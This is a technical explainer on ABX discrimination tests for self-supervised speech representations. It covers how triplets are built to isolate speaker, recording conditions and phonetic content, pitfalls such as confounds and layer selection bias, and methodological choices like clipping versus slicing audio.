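# ABX tests of speech representations: speaker identity, recording conditions and phonetic content

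## What an ABX test asks of a speech model

An ABX test measures which properties of speech recordings a computer model distinguishes. It uses sets of three audio snippets, A, B and X, called triplets. X shares a chosen property with A, such as the word or the speaker, and differs from B in that property. The model turns each snippet into numbers, and the test checks whether the numbers for X are closer to those for A than to those for B. The ABX score is the percentage of triplets in which A is closer, and the ABX error rate is 100 minus that percentage. Guessing gives 50% on both.

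Researchers mostly apply the test to self-supervised speech models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of speech without transcripts. Speech recognition and speaker verification systems build on these networks. Nobody decides by hand what the numbers inside them represent, and an ABX test is one way to find out.

### From a waveform to vectors

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that processes this list in two stages. First, a stack of sliding filters turns each 25-millisecond stretch of sound into a vector, a list of numbers that you can picture as a point in space. The filters advance about 20 milliseconds at a time. Each step is a frame, and a second of speech yields about 49 frames.

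In the second stage, a Transformer, a type of network also used in text models, recomputes each frame's vector using the vectors of all the other frames in the recording. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 does this in 12 successive layers and the larger in 24. Each layer outputs a table with one row per frame and 768 columns (1,024 in the larger version). Any of these tables is a representation, or embedding, of the audio, so the smaller version produces 12 representations of one second of speech, each containing about 37,000 numbers.

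The training hides about half of the frames from the Transformer. For each hidden frame, the network must pick the right code from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones, taken from other hidden frames of the same recording. The training uses no labels for words, speech sounds or speakers. Later models vary this task. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) explain in *InsideSSL* that HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden stretch belongs to, and that WavLM does the same from audio with added noise or overlapping speech.

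Any voice can produce any vowel in any room, so speaker, phonetic content and recording conditions vary independently. A vector with 768 components can encode all three at once, because each can shift the vector in its own direction. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for such directions in an older family of networks, which predict upcoming frames from past ones. They averaged the frame vectors for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 speech sounds, then found the directions along which each set of averages differed most. In their largest model, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its nearest speech-sound direction averaged only 0.13, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). They could not explain why the networks encoded speaker information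 at all, since training only required the networks to distinguish sounds from the same speaker.

Recording conditions, meaning the room, the microphone and the noise, also affect the vectors. When Sadok and Alameda-Pineda added noise to recordings or shifted the pitch of recordings, the vectors changed, though less in the deep layers of WavLM than in its early ones. In wav2vec 2.0, sensitivity to every disturbance they tried rose sharply again in the last two layers. Simple classifiers identified speech sounds best from layers 7 and 8 of WavLM and HuBERT, and pitch and speaker best from early layers.

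A frame's vector also contains information from outside its own 20 milliseconds, because the Transformer uses the whole recording to compute it. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that a single frame's vector encodes information about the preceding and following sounds, again along roughly perpendicular directions.

### One set of vectors, two tests

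The words "beg" and "bag" each consist of three phones, or single speech sounds, and differ only in the middle one. A triphone is a phone together with its left and right neighbours, so "beg" is the triphone around its vowel. The segmental content of a recording is its sequence of consonants and vowels. If two people both say "beg", the segmental content is the same but the speaker identity differs, and the melody and recording conditions may differ too. *Independent and automatic evaluation of acoustic-to-articulatory inversion models* (2019) uses this pair of words to illustrate its triplets, some with one speaker and some with two.

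Suppose a model gives each recording a vector with only two components (real ones have hundreds), and that the first component mostly follows the vowel and the second mostly follows the voice. Three recordings come out like this:

- "beg" by speaker 1: (1, 1)
- "bag" by speaker 1: (4, 1)
- "beg" by speaker 2: (1, 3)

To test for the word, let A be speaker 1's "beg", B speaker 1's "bag" and X speaker 2's "beg". The straight-line distance is 2 from X to A and √(3² + 2²), about 3.6, from X to B. X is closer to A, which is the same word, so the triplet counts as correct.

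The speaker test keeps the same A and swaps the other two, so B is now speaker 2's "beg" and X is speaker 1's "bag". X shares the speaker with A but not the word. The distance from X to A is 3 and from X to B is again about 3.6, so this triplet is also correct. Both tests use the same three vectors with different labels. Each compares a pair that differs in either word or speaker with the pair that differs in both, and in a layout this regular the second pair is always further apart.

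Real recordings are less tidy, since nobody says a word exactly the same way twice. If a model's output barely depends on the speaker's voice, speaker 2's "beg" might land at (1, 1.2), and random variation might put speaker 1's "bag" at (4, 1.3). The word test succeeds easily, with a distance of 0.2 against 3.0. The speaker test narrowly fails, because X is 3.015 from A and 3.002 from B. When the difference between speakers is smaller than the ordinary variation between recordings, errors like this are about as common as correct answers, and the speaker score falls towards 50%.

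A representation can also fail when a change of speaker shifts it in the same direction as a change of vowel. Jansen, Dupoux and colleagues (2013) write in *A Summary of the 2012 JHU CLSP Workshop* that a main source of variation between speakers is the shape of the vocal cavity, which changes the formants, the resonances that also distinguish one vowel from another. If speaker 2's "beg" were at (3, 3) in the first layout, it would be nearer to speaker 1's "bag" than to speaker 1's "beg", and both triplets would be scored as errors.

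### From listeners to speech features

The procedure comes from experiments on people. In 1950, researchers at Bell Labs described an ABX listening test in which an observer hears A, then B, then X, and judges whether X is more like A or B. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has many such match-to-sample tasks, and they need not involve words. In an experiment in *On the relevance of acoustic measurements for creating realistic virtual acoustic environments* (2023), nine listeners heard three different sentences from the same man and chose whether A or B had the same room acoustics as X. Because the speaker was the same and the sentences all differed, listeners could rely only on the room acoustics.

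Speech engineers arrived at the machine version because they needed a way to compare representations without transcribed speech, which most languages lack. A speech recogniser works on features computed from the raw waveform, and the usual way to compare two sets of features was to build a recogniser on each, using transcripts, and count its errors. *Rapid evaluation of speech representations for spoken term discovery* (Carlin, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) proposed measuring instead how well a representation matches up the same word from different speakers. Its same/different task takes a collection of spoken words and computes a distance between every two of them with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that aligns sequences of different length. Every pair closer than some threshold counts as "same". As *Unsupervised feature learning for speech using correspondence and Siamese networks* (2020)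 describes, the threshold moves from zero to its maximum, and a single figure, the average precision, summarises the results. Jansen and colleagues ran the task on 11,000 word recordings, which make some 60 million pairs. They also noted that, for models trained with transcripts, average precision ranked representations exactly as the error rate of a phone recogniser did.

In 2013, Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues replaced the same/different task with ABX in *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task*. They argued that average precision, unlike an error rate, is hard to interpret. Average precision also depends on which words are in the collection, since long words and very different words are easier to tell apart. In an ABX triplet, the experimenter chooses the comparison, so A and B can be a minimal pair, two items that differ in a single respect.

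Schatz and colleagues used 6,839 recordings of isolated consonant-vowel syllables, spoken by 20 speakers of American English, 12 men and 8 women. From these they built three tasks. Two concern the phoneme, a phone considered as a unit that distinguishes words, and one concerns the talker, their word for the speaker. In their tasks X can match either A or B, but the examples here are labelled so that A is always the match.

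| Task | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme across talker | "ba", speaker 1 | "ga", speaker 1 | "ba", speaker 2 |
| Phoneme across context | "ga", speaker 1 | "ba", speaker 1 | "gu", speaker 1 |
| Talker across phoneme | "ba", speaker 1 | "ba", speaker 2 | "ga", speaker 1 |

In the first task, the model has to match recordings by consonant despite a change of voice, and in the second, despite a change of the following vowel. The third task reverses the first, so the model has to match recordings by voice despite a change of consonant. The method has therefore included a speaker test since its first paper, though most later work has used only the phone tasks.

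There were no self-supervised networks to test in 2013. Schatz and colleagues examined the classical features of speech recognition, which fixed formulas compute from the strength of each frequency in short windows of sound. The best known are mel-frequency coefficients (MFC). The "mel" stands for a frequency scale that, like the ear, resolves low frequencies more finely than high ones. These are some of the ABX error rates, where lower is better:

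| Features | Phoneme across talker | Phoneme across context | Talker across phoneme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MFC | 17.8% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| MFC with a linear frequency scale | 24.9% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| MFC with RASTA filtering | 16.7% | 13.8% | 21.0% |

Without the mel scale, phones are much harder to match across talkers and talkers are slightly easier to tell apart. With RASTA, a filter that suppresses the steady parts of the signal, phones match a little better across talkers and talkers are harder to tell apart. Schatz and colleagues interpret this as a form of speaker normalisation. For a plain mel spectrum, the phoneme-across-talker task worked best with 8 frequency channels and the talker task with 36. This fits the older finding that the fine detail of a spectrum carries the voice and its coarse shape carries the vowel.

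Improving one kind of information doesn't always weaken the other. Compressing the range between loud and soft frequencies lowered the error in all three tasks, whereas the RASTA filter made phones easier to tell apart but voices harder. A phone score alone could not have distinguished these two effects.

### Why researchers use it

ABX tests are appealing largely because they require no training. The alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the vectors, so its result depends partly on the classifier. Schatz and colleagues worried that a powerful classifier could make up for defects in the features and so conceal them. An ABX test uses only the distances between the vectors. *fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) describes it as measuring "what is directly extractable from the representations". This is narrower than all the information the vectors contain,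 so a low score does not prove that the information being tested is missing.

The test also needs little data. Ten recordings of "beg" and ten of "bag" by one person, perhaps ten seconds of speech, give 900 triplets with "beg" as the matching word: ten choices for A, nine remaining for X and ten for B. These are enough for a first estimate, though they are not independent, since each recording appears in many triplets.

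An ABX test works on any representation for which one can compute a distance between two items. Poli and colleagues note that the vectors can have any number of dimensions, and can be continuous or reduced to codes from a finite list. The scale of the distances does not matter either. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021) gives this as a reason for choosing ABX, because absolute distances can vary from one trained model to the next and the test only compares two distances within the same model. So one can run the same test on 13 classical coefficients and on a layer with 1,024 dimensions, and compare their error rates. Thomas Schatz's doctoral thesis, *ABX-discriminability measures and applications* (2016), extends the argument to signals other than speech and categories other than phones.

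Millet and Dunbar (2020), in *Perceptimatic*, gave 184 listeners and a range of models the same ABX test on triplets of French and English speech. The better a model scored, the more its mistakes tended to fall on the same triplets as the listeners'. The exception was a recogniser trained on transcripts, which separated phones well but predicted the listeners' mistakes poorly.

An ABX test needs snippets labelled with the speaker, what they say, where each phone begins and ends, and, for a test of recording conditions, the room and microphone. These labels determine which triplets an experimenter can build, but they aren't used to compute the vectors or the distances.

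## Choosing triplets that differ in one respect

The labels on a corpus limit which triplets an experimenter can build, and the experimenter gives each labelled property a role. The ON property is the one under test, which A and X share and B does not. A BY property has the same value in A, B and X. An ACROSS property has the same value in A and B and a different one in X. ABXpy, a Python package that builds triplets from a table of labelled recordings, uses these three words as its settings.

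A BY property is the same for A, B and X, so it can neither help nor mislead the model. An ACROSS property differs between X and the other two, so it affects both distances alike, and the model has to match X with A despite the difference.

Suppose two speakers, Mia and Tom, each say the syllables "ba" and "ga" twice in an office and twice in a hall, always into the same microphone. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 recordings. The table lists five tests on these recordings, each with an example triplet. The numbers 1 and 2 after a syllable mark the first and second take.

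| Test | ON | BY | ACROSS | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone within speaker | consonant | speaker, room | none | Mia, office, "ba" 1 | Mia, office, "ga" 1 | Mia, office, "ba" 2 |
| Phone across speaker | consonant | room | speaker | Mia, office, "ba" 1 | Mia, office, "ga" 1 | Tom, office, "ba" 1 |
| Speaker, same syllable | speaker | room, syllable | none | Mia, office, "ba" 1 | Tom, office, "ba" 1 | Mia, office, "ba" 2 |
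| Speaker across rooms | speaker | syllable | room | Mia, office, "ba" 1 | Tom, office, "ba" 1 | Mia, hall, "ba" 1 |
| Room, same speaker and text | room | speaker, syllable | none | Mia, office, "ba" 1 | Mia, hall, "ba" 1 | Mia, office, "ba" 2 |

In the tests without an ACROSS property, A and X are always Mia's two takes of "ba" in the office, so the choice of B determines whether the triplet tests the phone, the speaker or the room. This works because the corpus is a minimal-difference set, meaning that for each recording it contains others that differ from it, as far as possible, in only one property.

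Moving a property from BY to ACROSS and comparing the two scores measures how much variation in that property lowers the score. Schatz, Turnbull and colleagues (2017) used this comparison in *A Quantitative Measure of the Impact of Coarticulation on Phone Discriminability* to study how neighbouring sounds change a phone. Each triplet came from one speaker. When the neighbouring sounds were in BY, the words for A, B and X could be "beet", "boot" and "beet". When the preceding sound was in ACROSS, X became a word like "seat", and when the following sound was in ACROSS, X became a word like "bean". On classical speech features, the ABX score for the English vowel in "beet" fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points when a neighbouring sound changed, and the score for the vowel in "book" fell by 13.5.

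### Counting the triplets

Take the speaker test with room and syllable in BY. Only recordings with the same room and the same syllable can meet in a triplet, so the 16 recordings split into four groups of four. Each group gives two cells, one where Mia is the speaker of A and X and one where Tom is. A cell is the set of all triplets that share the same values of the ON, BY and ACROSS properties. This is the whole cell for Mia, the office and "ba":

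| A | B | X |
|---|---|---|
| Mia 1 | Tom 1 | Mia 2 |
| Mia 1 | Tom 2 | Mia 2 |
| Mia 2 | Tom 1 | Mia 1 |
| Mia 2 | Tom 2 | Mia 1 |

Each cell has two choices for A, one remaining take for X and two choices for B, which makes four triplets, or 32 across the eight cells.

Now move the room to ACROSS and keep the syllable in BY. A and B come from one room and X from the other, so the cells are the combinations of syllable, speaker of A, and room of A. There are again eight. In the cell for Mia, "ba" and the office, X comes from the hall:

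| A (office) | B (office) | X (hall) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia 1 | Tom 1 | Mia 1 |
| Mia 1 | Tom 1 | Mia 2 |
| Mia 1 | Tom 2 | Mia 1 |
| Mia 1 | Tom 2 | Mia 2 |
| Mia 2 | Tom 1 | Mia 1 |
| Mia 2 | Tom 1 | Mia 2 |
| Mia 2 | Tom 2 | Mia 1 |
| Mia 2 | Tom 2 | Mia 2 |

Either of Mia's two takes in the hall can now be X, where before only one could, because neither can be the recording used as A. The eight cells contain eight triplets each, or 64 in total.

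A and X must always be different recordings. A recording is at distance zero from itself, so a triplet with the same recording as A and X would count as correct whatever the model did. In the first cell, allowing these triplets would add four to the four real ones, and a model that guessed on the real ones would score 75%. ABXpy prevents this by removing A from the candidates for X. When several properties are in ACROSS, it also requires X to differ from A in all of them. For example, with room and syllable in ACROSS, if A is Mia's "ba" in the office, X must be her "ga" in the hall.

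What happens to a property with no role at all? If the experimenter tests ON speaker BY syllable and forgets about the room, the corpus gives 192 triplets of four sorts:

| Rooms | Triplets | Effect of the room |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and X in one room | 32 | none |
| A and B in one room, X in the other | 64 | equal on both distances |
| A and X in one room, B in the other | 32 | favours the correct answer |
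| B and X in one room, A in the other | 64 | favours the wrong answer |

A model whose vectors encode the room and nothing about the voice would get the 32 favourable triplets right and the 64 unfavourable ones wrong, and guess on the other 96. Its score would be about 42%, which is below chance and doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes speakers. With a less balanced corpus, failing to control for the room can raise the score instead.

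### When speaker and room change together

In many corpora of read speech, each person records at home, in one room and on one microphone. The speaker and the recording conditions are then confounded, so the data can't separate their effects. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation*, built a speaker recognition benchmark from the crowdsourced Multilingual LibriSpeech corpus and warned that a system could tell its speakers apart by their equipment. Before building the benchmark, they ran all the source recordings through a noise-removal program. This reduces the differences between devices and rooms but may not remove them, and it may also alter the voices.

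*What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) examined three kinds of speaker embedding, vectors designed to identify a voice, on a dataset recorded with six handsets. A classifier could identify the handset from any of the three, with accuracy well above the 16.7% expected from guessing.

Suppose Mia records only in the office and Tom only in the hall, and a model encodes only the room, as 0 for the office and 5 for the hall. Every speaker triplet then has A and X in one room and B in the other, so the model scores 100% on speakers without encoding anything about the voice. Controlling for the room with BY or ACROSS doesn't help, because BY needs a recording of Tom in Mia's room to serve as B, and ACROSS needs a recording of Mia in another room to serve as X. Neither recording exists, so no triplets can be formed, which at least makes the problem visible.

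In the full corpus, this model scores about 50%, which is chance level, on the test with the room in ACROSS, because Mia's recording in the hall is at a distance of 5 from both her own office recording and Tom's.

Putting the room in ACROSS can also lower the score of models that do encode the voice. Suppose a change of speaker moves a vector by 2, and a change of room moves it by 5 in a perpendicular direction. With the room in BY, X is 0 from A and 2 from B, apart from ordinary variation between takes. With the room in ACROSS, X is 5 from A and √(5² + 2²), about 5.4, from B. The difference has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, and variation between takes can easily reverse it. Because the score can fall even though the vectors encode the speaker just as strongly, it helps to report both scores.

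A speaker test across rooms needs at least two speakers who have each recorded the same material in the same two rooms. It doesn't need repetitions. With two speakers, two rooms and two items, one take of each gives eight recordings and eight triplets across rooms. The same recordings give no triplets for the test with the room in BY, which needs repeated takes. It is hard to persuade the same people to record in several places.

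Some corpora avoid this by replaying existing speech. Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018), in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, took 3,903 files by 300 speakers from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, and played them through a loudspeaker in two furnished rooms. Twelve microphones in each room recorded the speech with each of three kinds of background noise and with none, producing 374,688 files. The loudspeaker turned by ten degrees every hour to imitate head movement, and Richey and colleagues shuffled the files so that no voice would always come from the same angle.

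They also measured how much a change in recording conditions affects a conventional speaker identification system. They gave it clean recordings of each speaker and tested it on other recordings of the same people. Its equal error rate, the error at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 5.7% on clean audio, about 11% on the near microphones, and 15% to 17% on those across the room.

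Replaying has two drawbacks for ABX tests. First, the LibriSpeech readers recorded the source files on their own equipment, and the loudspeaker reproduces traces of that equipment along with the voice. Mia's replayed speech carries these traces in both rooms, so A and X can still match partly because of her original microphone. Second, the same performance is replayed in every room. If A is a sentence in room 1 and X is the same file in room 2, the two match in every hesitation and breath, which makes the triplet far too easy. A and X therefore have to come from different source files, which Richey and colleagues ensured in their speaker experiments by using different book chapters.

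*Libri-adhoc40* (2021) describes a similar corpus, with LibriSpeech audio from 331 speakers replayed in a very reverberant office and in an echo-free chamber. Forty identical microphones made the office recordings and a portable recorder made the chamber recordings, so the recording device changes with the room. A test ON room would also test the device. *NISP* (2020) describes a multilingual corpus in which every speaker used the same microphone and read five shared sentences. The microphone is therefore a BY factor for the whole corpus, but recording took place in a quiet room at each of several educational institutions, so the room can still differ between speakers.

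Accent is harder to isolate than recording conditions. The same person can in principle be recorded in two rooms, but almost nobody has two native accents, so A and B have to come from different people. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation*, used three speakers per triplet. X and A might be "water" from two Scottish speakers, and B "water" from a Southern English speaker. X and A then can't match just because they come from the same person, but A and B still differ in voice as well as accent, and it takes a large number of speakers to even this out. Only four of the 13 accents in their corpus had enough speakers, and none of the others had more than four speakers. Recording more words from the same people wouldn't have helped. Two speakers for each of two accents, for example, can be assigned to A, B and X in only eight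 ways, however many words each of them says.

### Where minimal differences come from

Most phone tests cut their snippets out of continuous speech. A forced aligner, a speech recogniser that is given the transcript, marks where each phone begins and ends, and the experimenter collects all snippets with the right labels. For their study of neighbouring sounds, Schatz, Turnbull and colleagues took 242,654 phones from about six hours of newspaper articles read aloud by 20 Americans. They didn't need new recordings, and with so many snippets a phone usually occurs several times with the same neighbours and speaker.

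These snippets are matched only on their labelled properties. Two cuts of the same triphone still differ in pitch, speed, loudness and position in the sentence. Such differences average out over many triplets unless they correlate with the ON property. If one speaker always reads faster, a speaker test also measures speed.

Alignment also needs a transcript, and the model's frames have to be short enough to fit the cuts. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) notes that Mimi, a network that compresses audio into codes, produces one code every 80 milliseconds. The phones in the newspaper readings lasted about 89 milliseconds on average (six hours divided by their number), so one code usually covers parts of two phones. An ABX score for Mimi therefore also reflects the sounds next to the phone being tested.

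An experimenter can instead select whole recordings using metadata about who spoke, where, when and with what microphone. *Establishing degrees of closeness between audio recordings along different dimensions* (Fily, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2024) does this with archived recordings of Na and Naxi, two languages of southwest China, including seven tellings of one folk tale by the same person. This method requires no transcripts or alignment, so it suits languages that have neither.

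Choosing triplets that differ in one respect requires unusually careful notes, and it leaves each condition with very few recordings, sometimes only one. Anything peculiar to that session then counts as part of the condition. Fily and colleagues suggest, for example, that two tellings came out as similar because a native listener was present at both. According to their metadata, these were also the only two tellings recorded with a headset microphone in a damped room in 2014. The listener may well be the reason, but these recordings can't establish that.

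Altering the audio gives the smallest differences. If reverberation is added to one take of "ba", the copy differs from the original only in reverberation. In *Evaluating speech features with the minimal-pair ABX task (II)*, a follow-up to their first ABX paper, Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues (2014) added car noise, babble and white noise to syllables at several levels, and applied filters that distort speech much as a microphone or a room does. For a test ON reverberation, A can be the plain version of take 1, B the reverberant version of take 1, and X the plain version of take 2. This puts the take in ACROSS. If X and B came from the same take and A from another, the triplet would favour the wrong answer because X and B would share a performance.

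Artificial reverberation only approximates a real room. Richey and colleagues made their corpus partly because they considered simulated rooms inaccurate, and their results offer some support. Their speech recogniser had been trained on speech with artificial reverberation, yet its word error rate rose from 9.3% on the source files to 19.0% on distant microphones without added noise. A model might also react to traces of the processing that no real room leaves. A test on altered audio shows only how the vectors respond to that alteration, and recordings from real rooms are needed to check whether they respond the same way to real reverberation.

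Synthetic speech can also create differences that no filter can make, such as moving the stress in a word. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic speech with real recordings of words that differ only in stress, pitch accent or tone. For the English part, ten people each read 60 sentences in a studio, with word pairs such as the noun and the verb "permit". These 600 readings yielded 4.6 minutes of usable words, and a native speaker had to check the stress in each.

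The synthetic version was much cheaper, and for Japanese and Mandarin it worked almost as well. Scores on synthetic and natural speech were closely correlated across layers, typically at 0.93, and choosing a model's best layer on synthetic speech raised the error rate on natural speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. For English stress, the correlation was 0.85 with one synthesiser and only 0.50 with another, and choosing the layer on synthetic speech raised the error rate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That increase matters because the middle half of the models tested were within 1.7 points of each other.

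### What "across speaker" means in different papers

Two error rates for phones "across speakers" may come from different tests. *GSLM2* (2026) and *MauBERT* (2025) use the strict definition, in which A and B come from one speaker and X from another. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) specifies only that X has a different speaker than A and B, not whether A and B share one. In *LAST* (2024), "across" means only that the input comes from different speakers. Zhong and colleagues need both definitions, since A and B share a speaker in their phone tests but can't in their accent tests. Their table of conditions lists "speaker" under "across" for both tests, and only the examples in the text show the difference.

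A model can pass a triplet when A and B come from the same speaker and fail it when they don't. Suppose the first component of each vector encodes the vowel and the second encodes the voice. Let A be speaker 1's "beg" at (1, 7), B be speaker 1's "bag" at (4, 7), and X be speaker 2's "beg" at (1, 3). X is 4 from A and 5 from B, so the triplet is correct. If B is instead "bag" from a third speaker whose voice happens to resemble speaker 2's, at (4, 3), X is only 3 from B and the triplet counts as an error, although the vectors separate the vowels as well as before. The choice of third speaker can also turn an error into a correct triplet, but these accidents still add noise and can shift the score.

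Papers also differ in which distances they compare. Fily and colleagues compare the distance from A to X with the distance from A to B, instead of measuring both distances from X. The description in *MauBERT* reads the same way, though the wording may just be loose. The choice hardly matters in tests without an ACROSS property, because A and X can be swapped.

With an ACROSS property, measuring from A instead of X changes the test. In the introduction's example, speaker 1's "beg" was at (1, 1), speaker 1's "bag" at (4, 1) and speaker 2's "beg" at (1, 3), and both the word test and the speaker test succeeded when measured from X. Measured from A, speaker 1's "beg", both tests compare the same two distances, 3 for the change of word and 2 for the change of speaker, so the word test succeeds and the speaker test fails. Measuring from A therefore shows which of the two properties moves the vectors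 further, and a model that encodes both can't pass both tests.

### Checking a set of triplets

Most of these mistakes are easy to find before any audio goes into a model, using only the table of labels.

1. List every property that you have labels for and give each one a role. If a property has none, count how often X shares it with A and how often with B.
2. Make a table of the ON property against every other property, such as speakers against rooms, microphones and recording dates. If each speaker appears in only one column, the test can't separate the two.
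3. Count the triplets in each cell, and also the different speakers and recordings behind them. A thousand triplets from two speakers still describe two speakers.
4. Check that A and X are never the same recording, and that replayed or processed copies of one take don't end up as X and A, or as X and B.
5. Look for sentences that everyone reads. Zhong and colleagues left out the first 24 utterances of each speaker because these were the same for all, and a model could have matched snippets by the words around them.
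6. Confirm that A and B share every ACROSS property, or write down that they don't, and that the software measures distances from X.
7. Listen to twenty triplets chosen at random. Wrong boundaries, clipped words and mislabelled speakers are usually obvious.
8. Run the test once with the ON property equal in all three snippets. de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, did this for their tests of text models, and the scores fell to about 50%, as they should. A clearly different score means that the way of choosing A and B favours one of them.

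The last check can't detect a confound between speaker and room. If Mia recorded only in the office, three snippets of Mia all come from the office, so the score will be 50% however strongly the vectors depend on the room. Only the table in the second check shows the confound.

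## From audio snippets to distances

To turn a triplet's audio into distances, the experimenter has to pick a layer of the model, decide whether to cut the snippets out before or after the model processes the recording, and work out which frames belong to each snippet. They also have to choose a distance formula and a way to compare snippets of different lengths. Some of these choices change the error rate more than switching models does.

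### Which layer to test

A model with 24 layers gives 24 error rates for the same triplets. The development of SpidR 2.0, a self-supervised speech model with 12 layers that *GSLM2* describes, gives a good idea of how much the layer matters. SpidR 2.0 grew out of an older model, SpidR, through a series of changes, and its developers trained each version eight times from different random starting points. These are the mean ABX error rates on triphones for three of the versions:

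| Version | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SpidR | 5.25% | 10.90% |
| SpidR with the first two changes | 8.75% | 4.29% |
| SpidR 2.0 | 4.73% | 2.88% |

The version with two changes is 3.5 points worse than SpidR at layer 5 but 6.6 points better at layer 10. Testing every model at its last layer doesn't avoid the problem, because models perform best at different layers. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar the vectors of related words are in each layer of several models. HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large kept phonetic information up to the last layer, while wav2vec 2.0-Large had most of it in the middle. Speaker information declined in the later layers of every model, so a layer chosen for phones may be a poor choice for speakers. Reporting the score of every layer is therefore best.

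If a paper reports one score per model, the layer should be chosen on different data from the data used for the score. Suppose all 24 layers have a true error rate of 10%, and each measurement has a random error of about one percentage point. If these errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be around 8%, which makes the model look two points better than it is. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, which reduces the bias, but it always favours the model and is larger for models with more layers. One can divide the speakers into two halves, choose the layer on one half and report the score on the other.

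The error rate also varies between training runs of the same model. At SpidR's best layer, the standard deviation across the eight runs was 1.37 points, compared with 0.12 for SpidR 2.0. A small difference between two models that were each trained once may therefore be due to chance.

### Cutting before or after the model

There are two ways to get the vectors for a snippet. Clipping cuts the snippet out of the waveform and gives the model only that piece. Slicing gives the model the whole recording, then keeps the frames within the snippet. Because a Transformer computes each frame from all the others, the two methods produce different vectors for the same sound.

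Clipping guarantees that the vectors depend on nothing outside the snippet, but the model then gets a fraction of a second of speech with abrupt edges, although it was trained on much longer recordings. Slicing gives the model normal input, but words outside the snippet can influence the vectors. If A and X both come from sentences like "A permit is required" and B comes from "Some hotels permit smoking", the vectors for A and X can be close because of the words around "permit" rather than its stress.

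Sun and colleagues clipped their words for this reason. They mainly wanted to know whether models separate words that differ only in prosody (melody, loudness and rhythm). A and B came from one speaker and X from another. For example, A could be the noun "subject", B the verb "subject", and X the noun again. They tested every layer of 17 self-supervised models, some trained on English and others on Japanese, Mandarin or many languages.

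They also gave triplets to 33 native listeners of English, 18 of Japanese and 15 of Mandarin. The error rates below are for natural speech, using each model's best layer.

| Contrast | Word pairs | Speakers | Listeners | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English stress | 15 | 10 | 29% | 26% or lower |
| Japanese pitch accent | 23 | 10 | 9% | 19% or higher |
| Mandarin tone | 2,310 | 6 | 2% | 5% or higher |

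Every model did far better than chance and better than the classical features. On English stress, even the worst model beat the listeners, but on Japanese and Mandarin the listeners beat the best model. The comparison slightly favours the models, because each model's best layer was chosen on the same triplets. In four of the 15 English pairs, the unstressed vowel also weakens to a different sound. Both the listeners and the models made the fewest errors on pairs like "project" and "conduct", and their error rates for individual words correlated at 0.94, so part of what they detected was a change of vowel, which is segmental content.

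Sun and colleagues could compare clipping with slicing on the Japanese recordings because both members of each pair occurred in identical sentences, so the surrounding words could not help tell them apart. Slicing gave a lower error rate at the best layer for every model, by a median of 9.4 points, and its advantage grew with layer depth. This is consistent with deeper layers having had more opportunity to mix in information from the rest of the sentence.

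That information can be legitimate evidence, since a listener would use it too. The rest of a sentence shows how high the speaker's voice normally is, and an accent can affect the pitch of the words after it. The clipped scores therefore understate how well the models separate pitch accents in continuous speech, and the 9.4 points don't show that slicing gives the models an unfair advantage.

Clipping was still good enough for choosing a model or a layer. The two methods' error rates by layer correlated at 0.93 for the median model, and their rankings of the models correlated at 0.91.

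Choi and colleagues got seemingly opposite results. When they sliced words from HuBERT-Large, all word pairs were about equally similar, whether the words were identical, similar in sound or unrelated. Clipping made the differences much clearer. But they measured the size of the similarities, whereas an ABX test depends only on their order, which can be right even when the differences are small. Their words also came from different sentences, so slicing added variation that Sun and colleagues had eliminated.

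The experimenter has to use the same method for A, B and X. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, searched for spoken words in whole recordings using XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. The search worked less well when they clipped the query word before encoding it. They attributed this to the mismatch with the recordings, which the model had encoded whole.

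An experimenter can check for leaking context by running the sliced test on the wrong frames, such as those of the word before the snippet. If the score is still well above 50%, the surrounding audio carries information about the answer. The experimenter then has to decide whether that information is legitimate, as with pitch, or comes from a flaw in the choice of sentences. Snippet length also matters, particularly in tests of room and content.

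### Which frames belong to the snippet

Slicing requires a rule for turning times into frame numbers. If the frames are Δ milliseconds apart and the count starts at 0, frame i covers the time from iΔ to (i + 1)Δ, and its centre is at (i + ½)Δ. The rule in the fastabx library by Poli and colleagues keeps a frame if its centre lies within the snippet. For a snippet from t₁ to t₂:

- first frame = t₁/Δ − ½, rounded up
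- last frame = t₂/Δ − ½, rounded down, and included

Poli and colleagues found that the evaluation code for Libri-Light, a corpus of English audiobooks that many papers use for ABX tests, leaves out the last frame. This is an easy mistake to make because a Python slice stops just before its end index.

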